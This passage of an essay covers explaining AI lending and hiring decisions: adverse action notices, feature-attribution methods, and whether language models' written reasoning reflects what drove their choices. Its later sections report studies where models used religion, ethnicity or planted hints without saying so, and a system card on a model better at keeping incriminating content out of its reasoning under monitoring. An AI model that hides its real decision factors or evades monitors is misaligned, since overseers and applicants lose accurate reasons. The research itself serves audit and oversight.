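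Chockler and Halpern would also have the regulator check combinations of features. Features that the regulator has not allowed must reveal nothing, or almost nothing, about the characteristic beyond what the allowed ones reveal. But 30 features have more than a billion combinations, and few applicants will share the same values on many features at once, so a regulator could check only a small fraction of the combinations.

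### Deleting the field

A lender with a short list of inputs can delete the protected field and examine the rest. This doesn't work for a language model that reads a whole CV, because every phrase is a possible feature and the combinations are practically endless. A person's wording can also indicate their race, even when the facts they state do not. Sharma cites a 2024 *Nature* study by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that language models assigned systematically worse outcomes to speakers of African American English on the basis of dialect alone.

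Deleting the field shows that the model did not receive the characteristic as a separate input. Regulation B generally forbids such an input. But deletion doesn't show that the model ignored the characteristic, since the models in Rozado's audit could still infer sex from names. Being able to infer sex doesn't prove that a model uses it either, just as a recruiter can notice a woman's name without marking her down.

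Sharma suggests going further and screening the text itself. One program would estimate how strongly an application reveals the applicant's group, and another would rewrite it, perhaps in standard English, before it went to the language model. Researchers have not thoroughly tested whether such rewriting preserves the meaning. It could also remove qualifications. Derek Mobley's CV, for example, listed his education at Morehouse College, which also suggests his race.

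An auditor can test whether a model uses such a cue by changing the cue and keeping the qualifications the same. This is easy for a name. Replacing Morehouse is harder, because someone has to decide which other colleges have equal standing. An employer's expert and an applicant's expert could choose different colleges and get different results from the same model.

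## Feature attribution and the reasons given for refusing credit

An investigator who runs a paired test has to guess which line of the file to change. Feature attribution instead divides the model's output among all the inputs, giving each a positive or negative share. American lenders have long done something similar, because federal law requires them to tell applicants why they were refused credit.

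### The duty to give reasons

A lender that refuses credit to a consumer must send an adverse action notice, usually within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either state the reasons or explain how to ask for them. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, requires the reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal grounds for the refusal. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Title VII imposes no similar duty on employers, so rejected job applicants often get no explanation.

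The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though it suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

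A lender that refused a woman mainly because of her sex would have to say so in the notice of refusal. Few lenders would admit this, but courts have described the duty to give reasons as partly preventive, because lenders who know they must explain their decisions have less room to discriminate. The notice also lets borrowers correct mistakes and improve their credit.

### Points and averages

Traditional credit scoring systems award points for each factor and approve applicants whose total reaches a pass mark. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average are the principal reasons. Other methods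 are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

The choice of average can change the reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and an applicant scores 77:

| Factor | Applicant | Average at or just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 42 | 12 | 44 | 14 |
| Income | 25 | 29 | 4 | 45 | 20 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 18 | 8 | 19 | 9 |
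| Age of car | 12 | 13 | 1 | 17 | 5 |
| Total | 77 | 102 | 25 | 125 | 48 |

A lender that gives a rejected applicant two reasons would name payment history and length of residence if it compared her with applicants who barely passed, but income and payment history if it compared her with all applicants. Most of the lender's applicants earn far more than she does, so income is her biggest shortfall in the second comparison. Applicants who barely passed earn almost as little as she does, so income does not explain why they passed and she failed. Both notices comply with the regulation, and the lender does not have to disclose which comparison it made.

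### The withdrawn circulars

These comparisons are easy in a points system because each factor has its own score. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on many others, and the lender may not know exactly why the model refused someone. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex algorithms, rejected this as an excuse and barred lenders from using a complex model if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that because attribution tools only approximate a model, lenders had to be able to check the approximation, which the Bureau thought might be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

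In September 2023, the CFPB released another circular, about the checklist of common reasons on its sample forms (Federal Register, 2024). Lenders could not tick the nearest reason if it was not the real one. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. Such labels can also hide a proxy, because a borrower who reads "insufficient projected income" has no reason to ask who works in that profession.

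The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the Bureau said it now wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It said it was also cutting back enforcement, and it saw no strong reason for anyone to have relied on non-binding documents. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

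NCLC (2025) points out that the CFPB did not criticise the reasoning of any particular document it withdrew, and that the withdrawal left the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary unchanged. Those texts require accurate reasons, with no exception for complicated models. The commentary on the sample forms also covers lenders who tick the closest available reason. The 2026 credit rule did not change the duty either. Lenders now have roughly the same legal obligations as before, but less official guidance on how specific to be and less reason to fear the CFPB.

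States can still act on inaccurate notices. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* makes the following allegations, which Earnest denies. Employees who refused an application chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used a school's rank, the type of degree and the average default rate among the school's former students, but the menu did not always include all three. Employees whose real reason was missing picked another. Earnest later used a separate model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce one, an employee with no insight into the lending model had to work out why it had refused the applicant.

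The attorney general also alleged that one of Earnest's models had penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants by scoring the default rates of their schools. An applicant who received a notice naming her school's default rate would at least have known what to challenge. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan. A list of the data will not show which items mattered, so the lender will still have to work that out.

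### Shapley values

SHAP, the best-known attribution method for complex models, comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is playing. His method adds the members one at a time, records how much each one changes the winnings, and averages each member's changes over every possible order. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied this idea to models, treating the inputs as team members and the output as the winnings.

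Write *v*(*S*) for the output we would expect from the model if we knew only the applicant's inputs in the set *S*. With *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The values of all the inputs add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output.

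The refused applicant in the segregated town has *I* = *G* = *Z* = 1. Model B approves anyone with *I* = 1 and *G* = 0. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average output is 1/4, because the model approves a quarter of applicants. Her output is 0, so the attributions for *I*, *G* and *Z* must add up to −1/4.

To calculate *v*(*S*), the analyst has to fill in the inputs that are not in *S*. One way is to draw them from the town's population independently of the known inputs. If we know only that *Z* = 1, the expected output stays at 1/4, because model B doesn't use *Z*. The other way is to condition on the known inputs, drawing only from real applicants who match them. Everyone with *Z* = 1 also has *G* = 1, so the expected output falls to 0.

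The table shows how much each input changes the expected output in each of the six orders:

| Order | Independent: *I* | Independent: *G* | Independent: *Z* | Conditional: *I* | Conditional: *G* | Conditional: *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I*, *G*, *Z* | +1/4 | −1/2 | 0 | +1/4 | −1/2 | 0 |
| *I*, *Z*, *G* | +1/4 | −1/2 | 0 | +1/4 | 0 | −1/2 |
| *G*, *I*, *Z* | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
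| *G*, *Z*, *I* | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| *Z*, *I*, *G* | +1/4 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| *Z*, *G*, *I* | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| **Average** | **+1/8** | **−3/8** | **0** | **+1/12** | **−1/6** | **−1/6** |

The independent version correctly attributes the refusal to her group and assigns zero to neighbourhood. For model A, which uses neighbourhood, it assigns +1/8 to income, 0 to group and −3/8 to neighbourhood. The conditional version assigns +1/12 to income and −1/6 each to group and neighbourhood for both models. It runs the models only on files that match real applicants, and both models give the same results on those files, so it cannot show which factor either model used.

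The conditional version is therefore unsuitable for an adverse action notice. It could lead a lender using model B to list neighbourhood as a principal reason although the model never scored it, which the commentary forbids. The independent version avoids this mistake by running the model on files that match nobody, such as a group member who lives outside the district. Critics object that a model's behaviour on impossible files may be arbitrary because it was not trained on any. That objection is fair if the analyst wants to know how the model treats actual applicants, but it has much less force if the analyst wants to know which field the model uses.

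Conditional values are more useful for finding possible proxies. An analyst who knows each applicant's group can include it in the calculation even if the model never receives it. Group would then get a value of −1/6 under model A, which is a reason to check whether some other input reveals group membership.

In a points system, where the points for each factor are added together, a factor's independent Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average points for it. The commentary's comparison with all applicants is therefore a Shapley calculation, and its comparison with borderline applicants is the same calculation with a different reference group.

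### Reasons that attribution finds and misses

Attribution can detect a factor that a paired test misses. Another applicant in the town has *I* = 0 and *G* = *Z* = 1. Either her income or her group is enough for Model B to refuse her, so changing only one of them makes no difference. With independent replacement, her Shapley values are −1/8 for income and −1/8 for group. An investigator looking for a motivating factor would want to know the value for group.

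The figure does not prove that her group played a part, though. A program could check her income first and refuse her without ever reading her group. Another program could check her group first and still give the same outputs for every applicant. Their Shapley values would be identical, because the calculation uses only the outputs, not the steps that produced them.

Attribution can also miss a decisive factor. Suppose a different model gives these scores, the four types of applicant are equally common, and the pass mark is 85:

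| | Outside the group | In the group |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 40 | 70 |
| High income | 90 | 80 |

A group member with a high income scores 80 and is refused credit. Outside the group she would have scored 90 and passed, so her group membership is a but-for cause of the refusal. But its Shapley value is zero. Learning her group before her income raises the expected score from 70 to 75, learning it after her income lowers the expected score from 85 to 80, and the Shapley value is the average of these two changes. Income has a Shapley value of +10, so the lender has no negative factor to put in the notice.

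If the lender instead compares her with applicants who scored just above the pass mark, her group gets −10. A paired test would give the same result. The model is contrived, since it favours poorer members of the group and penalises richer ones, but machine-learning models can contain many such interactions that nobody designed.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, is a common alternative for neural networks. The analyst chooses a baseline file and moves from it to the applicant's file in small steps, changing all the inputs together. At each step, the analyst measures how sensitive the output is to each input. The attribution for input *i* is

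(applicant's value of *i* − baseline value of *i*) × (average sensitivity of the output to *i* along the path).

Model B can be written as *I* × (1 − *G*). If the baseline is the average applicant, with every input at 1/2, the refused high earner in the town gets the same attributions as before: +1/8 for income, −3/8 for group and 0 for neighbourhood. If the baseline has every input at 0, income gets +1/2 and group −1/2. The analyst again has to choose a comparison, and needs white-box access to the network because the sensitivities come from its internal calculations.

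### Impossibility and disagreement

Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline output. They are also linear, meaning that if a model is the sum of two smaller models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently flexible models such as neural networks, any method with both properties can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as predicting whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output.

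Suppose two lenders score applicants on their debts alone. Both give an average score of 60 and give one applicant 50, so completeness requires an attribution of −10 for debt in each case. At the first lender, paying off some debt would raise her score. The second lender gives lower scores to people who borrow very little, and paying off some debt would lower her score further. She can't tell from the −10 which of these lenders she is dealing with, or whether paying off debt would help.

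The regulation does not require lenders to tell applicants how to get approved, so a notice naming "debt" could be lawful at both lenders. But a borrower who reads it will probably pay off debt, which would be a mistake at the second lender.

The theorem shows that attributions can mislead, but not how often they do so on real credit models. In a points system, attributions are exact. As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, a lender can test whether less debt would help an applicant by lowering the debt in the file and checking the new score.

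Attribution methods also disagree in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues applied six methods to models trained on four datasets, including German credit records. The methods often differed on which features mattered most and in what order, and sometimes on whether a feature had raised or lowered the model's output. Data scientists mostly resolved such conflicts with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. A lender has to make the same choice and has an incentive to prefer the method that gives the least embarrassing reasons. A model's owner can also deliberately make the model's attributions misleading.

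### Tests on credit models

*Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting (FinRegLab, 2023)* reports how well these tools work in lending. FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to test various tools for producing notices for individual applicants, managing the risk of discrimination, and supervising models in general. Some tools gave reliable information about important aspects of a model's behaviour, but none was best at every task. The results depended on matching the tool to the model and the task, and on understanding the underlying data.

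Seven companies took part, including the lending-software firm Zest AI, and JPMorgan Chase was among the funders. Some of these organisations stand to gain if regulators accept such tools. However, one finding counted against attribution. Lenders have traditionally tried to reduce a disparity by finding the features that contribute most to it and removing or adjusting them, but automated searches through many alternative models produced options that were more accurate and had smaller disparities. Attribution may therefore be more useful for explaining a refusal than for fixing the model.

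Banning every model that lenders cannot explain perfectly could also keep some people from getting credit. About 20 per cent of American adults have too little credit history for the most widely used scores, according to FinRegLab. The figure is almost 30 per cent for Black and Hispanic consumers and about 16 per cent for white and Asian American ones. Machine-learning models can use other data, such as bank-account records, and might approve some of these people. When such a model refuses someone, an attribution that the lender has checked is probably a better explanation than an employee's guess from a drop-down menu.

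A simple check is to change the factors named in the notice to values typical of approved applicants and run the model again. The score should rise more than it does when the lender changes the same number of other factors. This check would reveal the error in the conditional attribution for model B, which attributes the refusal equally to group and neighbourhood although only a change of group leads to approval.

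Even a correct attribution does not show whether the lender or employer was allowed to use the factor. *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, by Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, discusses a model that the Austrian employment service designed to predict whether jobseekers would find work. The model openly lowered people's scores for being female, having caring responsibilities or holding a non-European citizenship. The service planned to support people with middling chances but not those with low chances. An attribution for a woman would correctly show that her sex had lowered her score, but not whether the model had misjudged her chances or accurately predicted how employers would treat her. Fahimi and colleagues think the remedy depends on which of these happened, because developers can correct a bad measurement but cannot remove employers' discrimination by editing the model. As *Manhart* shows,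 though, using an accurate prediction based on sex can still be unlawful.

### When the inputs are words

A conventional credit model has named inputs such as income and length of residence. A language model reads a bank statement, an employer's letter or a whole loan file, so its inputs are words. An attribution method can give each word a share of the decision, but this doesn't directly identify the reasons, because the evidence for a single reason may be spread across many words. For example, the model might infer a recent move from a date on one page, an address on another and a removal firm's bill on a third.

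An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every combination of inputs. Three inputs have eight combinations, but a thousand words have far too many to run, so analysts work with samples or with larger units of text. *ContextCite* (2024), by Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues, does both. It removes random selections of sentences from a document, records how likely the model still is to give its original answer, and fits a linear equation with a coefficient for each sentence. A lender could apply this to a loan file to see which sentences made a refusal more likely. But removing an applicant's employment history may not show how the model would decide if it ignored that history, because the model may treat a file without one as suspicious.

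Repeated cues are a more serious problem for detecting discrimination. Suppose a model takes 10 points off an application if it contains any sign that the applicant is a woman. One applicant's file contains five such signs: her first name, her title, a women's college, a netball team and a period of maternity leave. The model also deducts points for four permitted factors.

| Factor | Points lost | Shapley value, each sign treated separately | Shapley value, signs combined |
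|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of sex | 10 | −2 for each of five | −10 |
| Short time in current job | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Recent overdraft | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| High rent | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Recent move | 3 | −3 | −3 |

This example compares her file with one that contains none of these items. Removing any one of the five signs of her sex doesn't change her score, because the other four remain. The Shapley calculation divides their combined effect of −10 points equally, giving each sign −2. A lender that listed the four largest items would therefore name the job, the overdraft, the rent and the move, and would omit her sex, although it lowered her score by twice as many points as anything else.

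Treating the five signs as a single input solves the problem only if the analyst recognises all five. An analyst who combined four and overlooked the netball team would get −5 for the combination and −5 for netball, and removing the four together would still leave the score unchanged. With subtler cues, such as dialect, the analyst may not know what to combine.

The random variation that complicates paired tests also makes small attributions hard to measure. If a model refuses an applicant in about half of its runs, an effect of 2 percentage points would be too small to distinguish from noise even with 1,000 runs of each version of her file. *llmSHAP* (2025), by Filip Naudot and colleagues, examines which of the Shapley value's guarantees still hold when a language model's answers vary. The guarantee that an irrelevant sentence gets a share of zero fails, because the sentence can get a positive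 or negative share when two runs differ by chance. Analysts can avoid some of this noise if they can read the model's probability of answering "refuse" directly.

Feature attribution is harder when the model writes a chain of thought before it answers, because the answer then depends partly on the model's own text. An attribution for the answer alone may assign most of the weight to a phrase the model has just written, such as "unstable employment". To trace the decision back to the loan file, the analyst has to have the model rewrite its reasoning for every altered version of the file, which takes more computation and adds more variation.

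Lenders also cannot assume that a language model relies on the same factors as the model it replaces. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), Saeed AlMarri and colleagues compared a conventional machine-learning model with language models that predicted loan defaults without any special training. Shapley values showed that the language models picked up important signs of financial risk but ranked them quite differently from the conventional model. A lender that switched models but kept its old method of choosing reasons could send inaccurate notices.

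Regulation B divides lending systems into statistically sound scoring systems and "judgmental" systems, which include everything else. For a judgmental system, the CFPB's commentary requires the reasons for a refusal to be based on the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". A language model that reads a file and recommends a refusal probably counts as judgmental, but perhaps no person reviewed the file. The reasons must still be accurate, so the lender needs some evidence of which factors affected the model's recommendation.

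A lender can avoid many of these difficulties by using the language model only to extract facts from the file, such as income and time in the current job, and leaving the decision to a points system. The lender can then find the reasons for the notice by subtracting the applicant's points on each factor from a reference score. But the extracted facts can be tainted variables. If the language model extracts a shorter employment record from the same work history when the applicant has a woman's name, the notice will cite a short employment record. That reason would accurately describe what the points system scored but hide the discrimination in the extraction.

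## The reasons the model itself states

A language model that screens CVs or loan files often writes a chain of thought before it answers, and courts are used to evidence that looks similar. McDonnell Douglas had to give a reason for rejecting Percy Green, and lawyers generally trust a note made at the time of a decision more than an explanation prepared for trial. A chain of thought is written before the decision, can be produced for every file, and is not prepared for a lawsuit.

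A model's stated reasoning is another of its outputs, not a record of how it reached its answer. The same process generates both, and nothing in that process checks the reasoning against the causes of the answer. An applicant's file may have settled the answer before the reasoning starts, in which case the reasoning only justifies it. A forbidden factor may also shape the reasoning itself. Suppose a model reads a woman's name, calls the gap in her CV "concerning" where it would have called a man's "understandable", and rejects her because of the gap. The stated reasoning did lead to the rejection, but it doesn't mention that her gender changed how the model judged the gap.

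### Tests with planted hints

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons for the choice. In another part of the study, on questions about social stereotypes, the explanations often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the feature that had produced it, according to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026).

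Later researchers added a hint to the prompt and checked whether models that followed it said so. In 2025 Anthropic tried this on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that these models revealed the hint in only 1 to 20 per cent of the cases in which they used it. The same paper cites a 2026 study of twelve open-weight models, whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The training method predicted a model's score better than its size did.

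OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this newer model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and is better at controlling what it writes there. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it may not apply to ordinary CV screening. Loan files do not contain planted hints either, so none of these results shows how often a model would mention an applicant's sex or religion.

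### Searching for unstated factors

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (*Biases in the Blind Spot*, 2026) looked for factors that models used without stating them in more realistic decisions. They had seven models act as recruiters, loan officers and admissions officers and give a yes or no on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic student applications.

Most audits start from a list of characteristics that the auditor already suspects, but here a language model drew up the list. The researchers sorted the files for each task into ten clusters and gave OpenAI's o3 three files from each. Without seeing any decisions, o3 suggested attributes that might affect them, such as religious affiliation or a formal writing style, and wrote instructions for adding each attribute to a file and removing it. A second model followed these instructions to produce two versions of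 a file.

A third model then checked whether the two versions differed in any other way that might matter. The researchers kept a candidate factor only if at least 75 per cent of the sampled pairs passed this check, which eliminated 42 per cent of the factors. One test of age in hiring failed because the software had made applicants look older by adding jobs going back twenty years, which also gave them more experience.

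Each model under test decided on both versions of each file. The researchers applied McNemar's test to the pairs in which the decision flipped, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates. They started with 20 files per cluster and repeatedly doubled that number, dropping candidates that had almost no chance of reaching significance.

A factor with a significant effect counted as unstated only if the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of flipped decisions. Another model read the reasoning to judge whether the factor was cited. Repeating a fact from the file did not count as citing it, but dismissing the fact as irrelevant did. To save money, the researchers had already dropped any candidate that the model cited in more than 30 per cent of its decisions on unaltered files.

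The 30 per cent threshold is arbitrary, but moving it would change little, because models cited most factors either in more than half of the flipped decisions or in hardly any. The model that judged citations agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 examples, and it mostly erred by counting a factor as cited when the humans did not. The researchers also tested the method by instructing one model to apply particular biases, some secretly and others openly. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and never classed an open one as unstated.

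### What the models cited and what they left out

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 received two copies of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same debts. Over 2,500 applications, it approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped.

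Another applicant, a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564, sought a loan to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income a "strong income level" and approved the loan. A judge who read only the refusal would probably find it sensible, because the income is odd for a janitor. Overall, specifying a minority ethnicity raised approvals by 6.0 points, and the model cited ethnicity in 1.7 per cent of the flipped decisions.

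These citation rates probably understate how often a model mentioned religion when it affected the decision. Each model answered each version only once, with some randomness, so some decisions would have flipped by chance, and religion was correctly left out of the reasoning for those. For example, if 63 flips favoured the minority religion and 37 went the other way, religion might have caused only 26 of the 100. Similarly, the pattern across many files is good evidence that ethnicity mattered, but a single pair of answers, like the janitor's, is not.

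Claude Sonnet 4 openly cited most of the candidate factors for loans:

| Result for each candidate factor | Number |
|---|---|
| Cited in more than 30% of decisions on unaltered files, so not tested further | 68 |
| Cited in more than 30% of flipped decisions | 59 |
| No significant effect found | 22 |
| Unstated factor | 3 |
| **Total** | **152** |

The first row shows only that the model mentioned those 68 factors as reasons, because nobody tested whether they affected its decisions. The other models were similar, except for Grok 4.1 Fast. Without Grok, the six remaining models openly cited about 81 per cent of candidate factors across the three tasks, and 2.5 per cent turned out to be unstated factors. Some openly cited factors had large effects. In one hiring test, changing an applicant's address to the job's city raised the acceptance rate by 20 points, and the model cited location every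 time.

The 2.5 per cent amounts to 49 unstated factors, of which 22 concerned gender and 21 race, ethnicity or religion, though many were different ways of signalling the same characteristic. All 43 of these favoured women or minorities. The other six concerned language skills and formal writing. So the models stated most of their criteria, but most of those they left out are forbidden by law. Perhaps training is better at discouraging models from citing protected characteristics than at preventing those characteristics from influencing their decisions, but Arcuschin and colleagues did not test this.

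In the admissions task, Grok 4.1 Fast cited an applicant's apparent racial minority status in 67.5 per cent of its decisions on unaltered files, sometimes as a point in the applicant's favour. GPT-4.1 cited it in only 6 per cent but still admitted such applicants 2.6 points more often. On loan files, Grok sometimes noted the applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The method counts such a dismissal as a citation, so it would miss a model that called race irrelevant and then used it.

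Training a model to reason did not make it more likely to state these factors. Arcuschin and colleagues compared two models built on the same base, one of them trained to reason, and found three unstated factors in each. In an earlier study with planted hints, however, James Chua and Owain Evans found that reasoning models acknowledged the hint 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for other models. A planted hint is a separate remark, so a model can point to it more easily than to a slightly more generous reading of the same income. All seven models in the main study are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

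### Explanations that differ between applicants

Companies can also use a language model to explain a decision it did not make. Veldanda tested this by telling five models the outcome of a hiring, credit, medical or legal case and asking them to justify it. Each of the 80 scenarios had two versions with different demographic cues, usually names. The explanations for the two versions differed in length by about 30 words on average, and the differences were highly significant on all eight measures of length, tone and complexity.

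Those tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Veldanda tested whether the typical difference, ignoring its direction, was above zero. Almost any two texts differ somewhat, so the result would be significant even if neither group got worse explanations. Comparing two names from the same group would have shown how much variation to expect. In the résumé study by Keita and colleagues, the models' hiring rationales described women with more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness. But this mostly echoed the wording the researchers had put in the résumés, and a female name, title and pronouns alone rarely made a significant difference.

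Lenders might also want a language model to turn Shapley values into a readable letter. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested this in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They trained conventional models on data about borrowers, employees, school pupils and law students, leaving out protected characteristics. Five language models then explained the unfavourable predictions in up to 250 words, using the three inputs with the largest Shapley values. The researchers told the language models in the prompts that the predictive model had not used protected characteristics.

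When the law applicants' profiles included race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38 per cent of non-white applicants and 12 per cent of white applicants that race and gender had "played no role". Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced the share of them told this to 10 per cent. The disclaimers also left less room for the less important factors in applicants' files. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 per cent of these factors when the profiles included race, and 28.0 per cent when the researchers withheld it.

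These disclaimers correctly described the predictive model's inputs, but Claude knew this only from the prompt. The disclaimers are therefore not independent evidence that race was irrelevant. They repeat the lender's assurance and do not address proxies for race.

Some letters gave false reasons. GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 27.9 per cent of its letters to pupils in poor health, and in nearly half of those it presented health as a factor in the outcome, although the predictive model had never received that information. A lender that sent such a letter could confess to discrimination that had not happened. In the employment data, one to five years' experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. Women were more likely to have that much experience, so they received more of the false explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1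 made far fewer such errors, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between groups.

### Whether the decision needs the reasoning

A model's written reasoning is much more informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued this in 2025, distinguishing reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. They found that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor when they need the written reasoning to do it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises their result as showing that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well.

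OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports this view with 13 evaluations, some on gender and racial bias. Monitorability here means how well an observer can predict relevant facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI describes most leading reasoning models as "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". *Lie to Me* (2026) cites other research in which models seemed faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors.

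Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer, also helped OpenAI's monitors, but it helped less when the monitors saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it. An employer who receives only a score and a short rationale therefore has weaker evidence than one who can read the full chain of thought.

One can test whether a task needs written reasoning by comparing a model's accuracy with and without it. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found large gains from written reasoning in mathematics and logic, but a median gain of only 0.7 percentage points on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Checking a CV against a job description seems closer to the Wikipedia questions than to mathematics.

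Asking a model not to reason is not enough for this comparison. When Ariel and colleagues forbade any working on mathematics problems, 29 open-weight models still gave long answers about a third of the time. The researchers therefore also forced direct answers by writing the opening of each answer and stopping the model a few words later. On competition mathematics, one commercial model scored 2.7 points higher with reasoning than when asked for no working, but 16.0 points higher than when forced to answer directly. An auditor would need a similar method for the flagship models of three leading developers, which no longer let users switch reasoning off.

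In hiring, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared 18 models with and without a request for a written rationale. The résumés had no names but contained cues to ethnicity and gender, such as languages and hobbies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged 0.065 without the request and 0.072 with it when models compared two résumés, and 0.063 and 0.072 when they scored them. The effect of the request varied between models and showed no significant overall direction, so asking for a rationale is not a reliable way to reduce bias. CV screening evidently does not require written reasoning. The models made decisions without the request, and although some may have reasoned anyway, JEV, which Ul Haq and colleagues tested on real CVs, scores candidates without writing any text.

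A model may also write reasoning that does not change its answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted a small model, Qwen3-4B, after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. Its answer changed in only 32 per cent of queries. After the last change, it wrote another 760 word pieces on average. When the task was to choose a software tool, the answer hardly ever changed. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes read the decision to use a tool from a model's internal state before it had written anything. When they reversed the decision by altering that state, the model often justified the new decision in its reasoning.

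Choosing a tool differs from choosing an employee, but an auditor could run Datta and colleagues' test on a model that screens job applicants. If the model's immediate answer almost always matched its answer after reasoning, the company could hardly claim that the reasoning produced its decisions. A match in a single case would be weaker evidence, since the model might have reached the same answer in two different ways.

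To decide whether an applicant can afford a loan, a model might have to add up irregular income from three months of bank statements and compare it with the repayments. It may need to write out those sums, which an auditor can then check. But the sums do not explain why the model considered the remaining margin too small for one applicant and acceptable for another. The argument from necessity helps only if using the forbidden factor itself requires written steps. A model probably has to plan a complicated sabotage in text, but it can be slightly more suspicious of certain names without writing anything down. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly argue that reasoning can be necessary for a task and still omit some of the information that led to the answer.

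### Admissions, silence and pretext

If a chain of thought recommends rejecting a woman because she may soon take maternity leave, that is strong but not conclusive evidence that her sex affected the decision. Grok mentioned applicants' backgrounds while calling them irrelevant, and GPT-4o-mini cited pupils' health to explain predictions that had not used it. An investigator should remove the signs of her sex from the file and rerun it many times. If the rejection rate stays the same, the remark about maternity leave probably made no difference.

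A manager who read such a remark and let the rejection stand accepted a forbidden reason, which is the kind of human intent that the stricter reading of disparate treatment requires. If the company stored the remark but nobody read it, it is still evidence about the model but much weaker evidence of anyone's intent.

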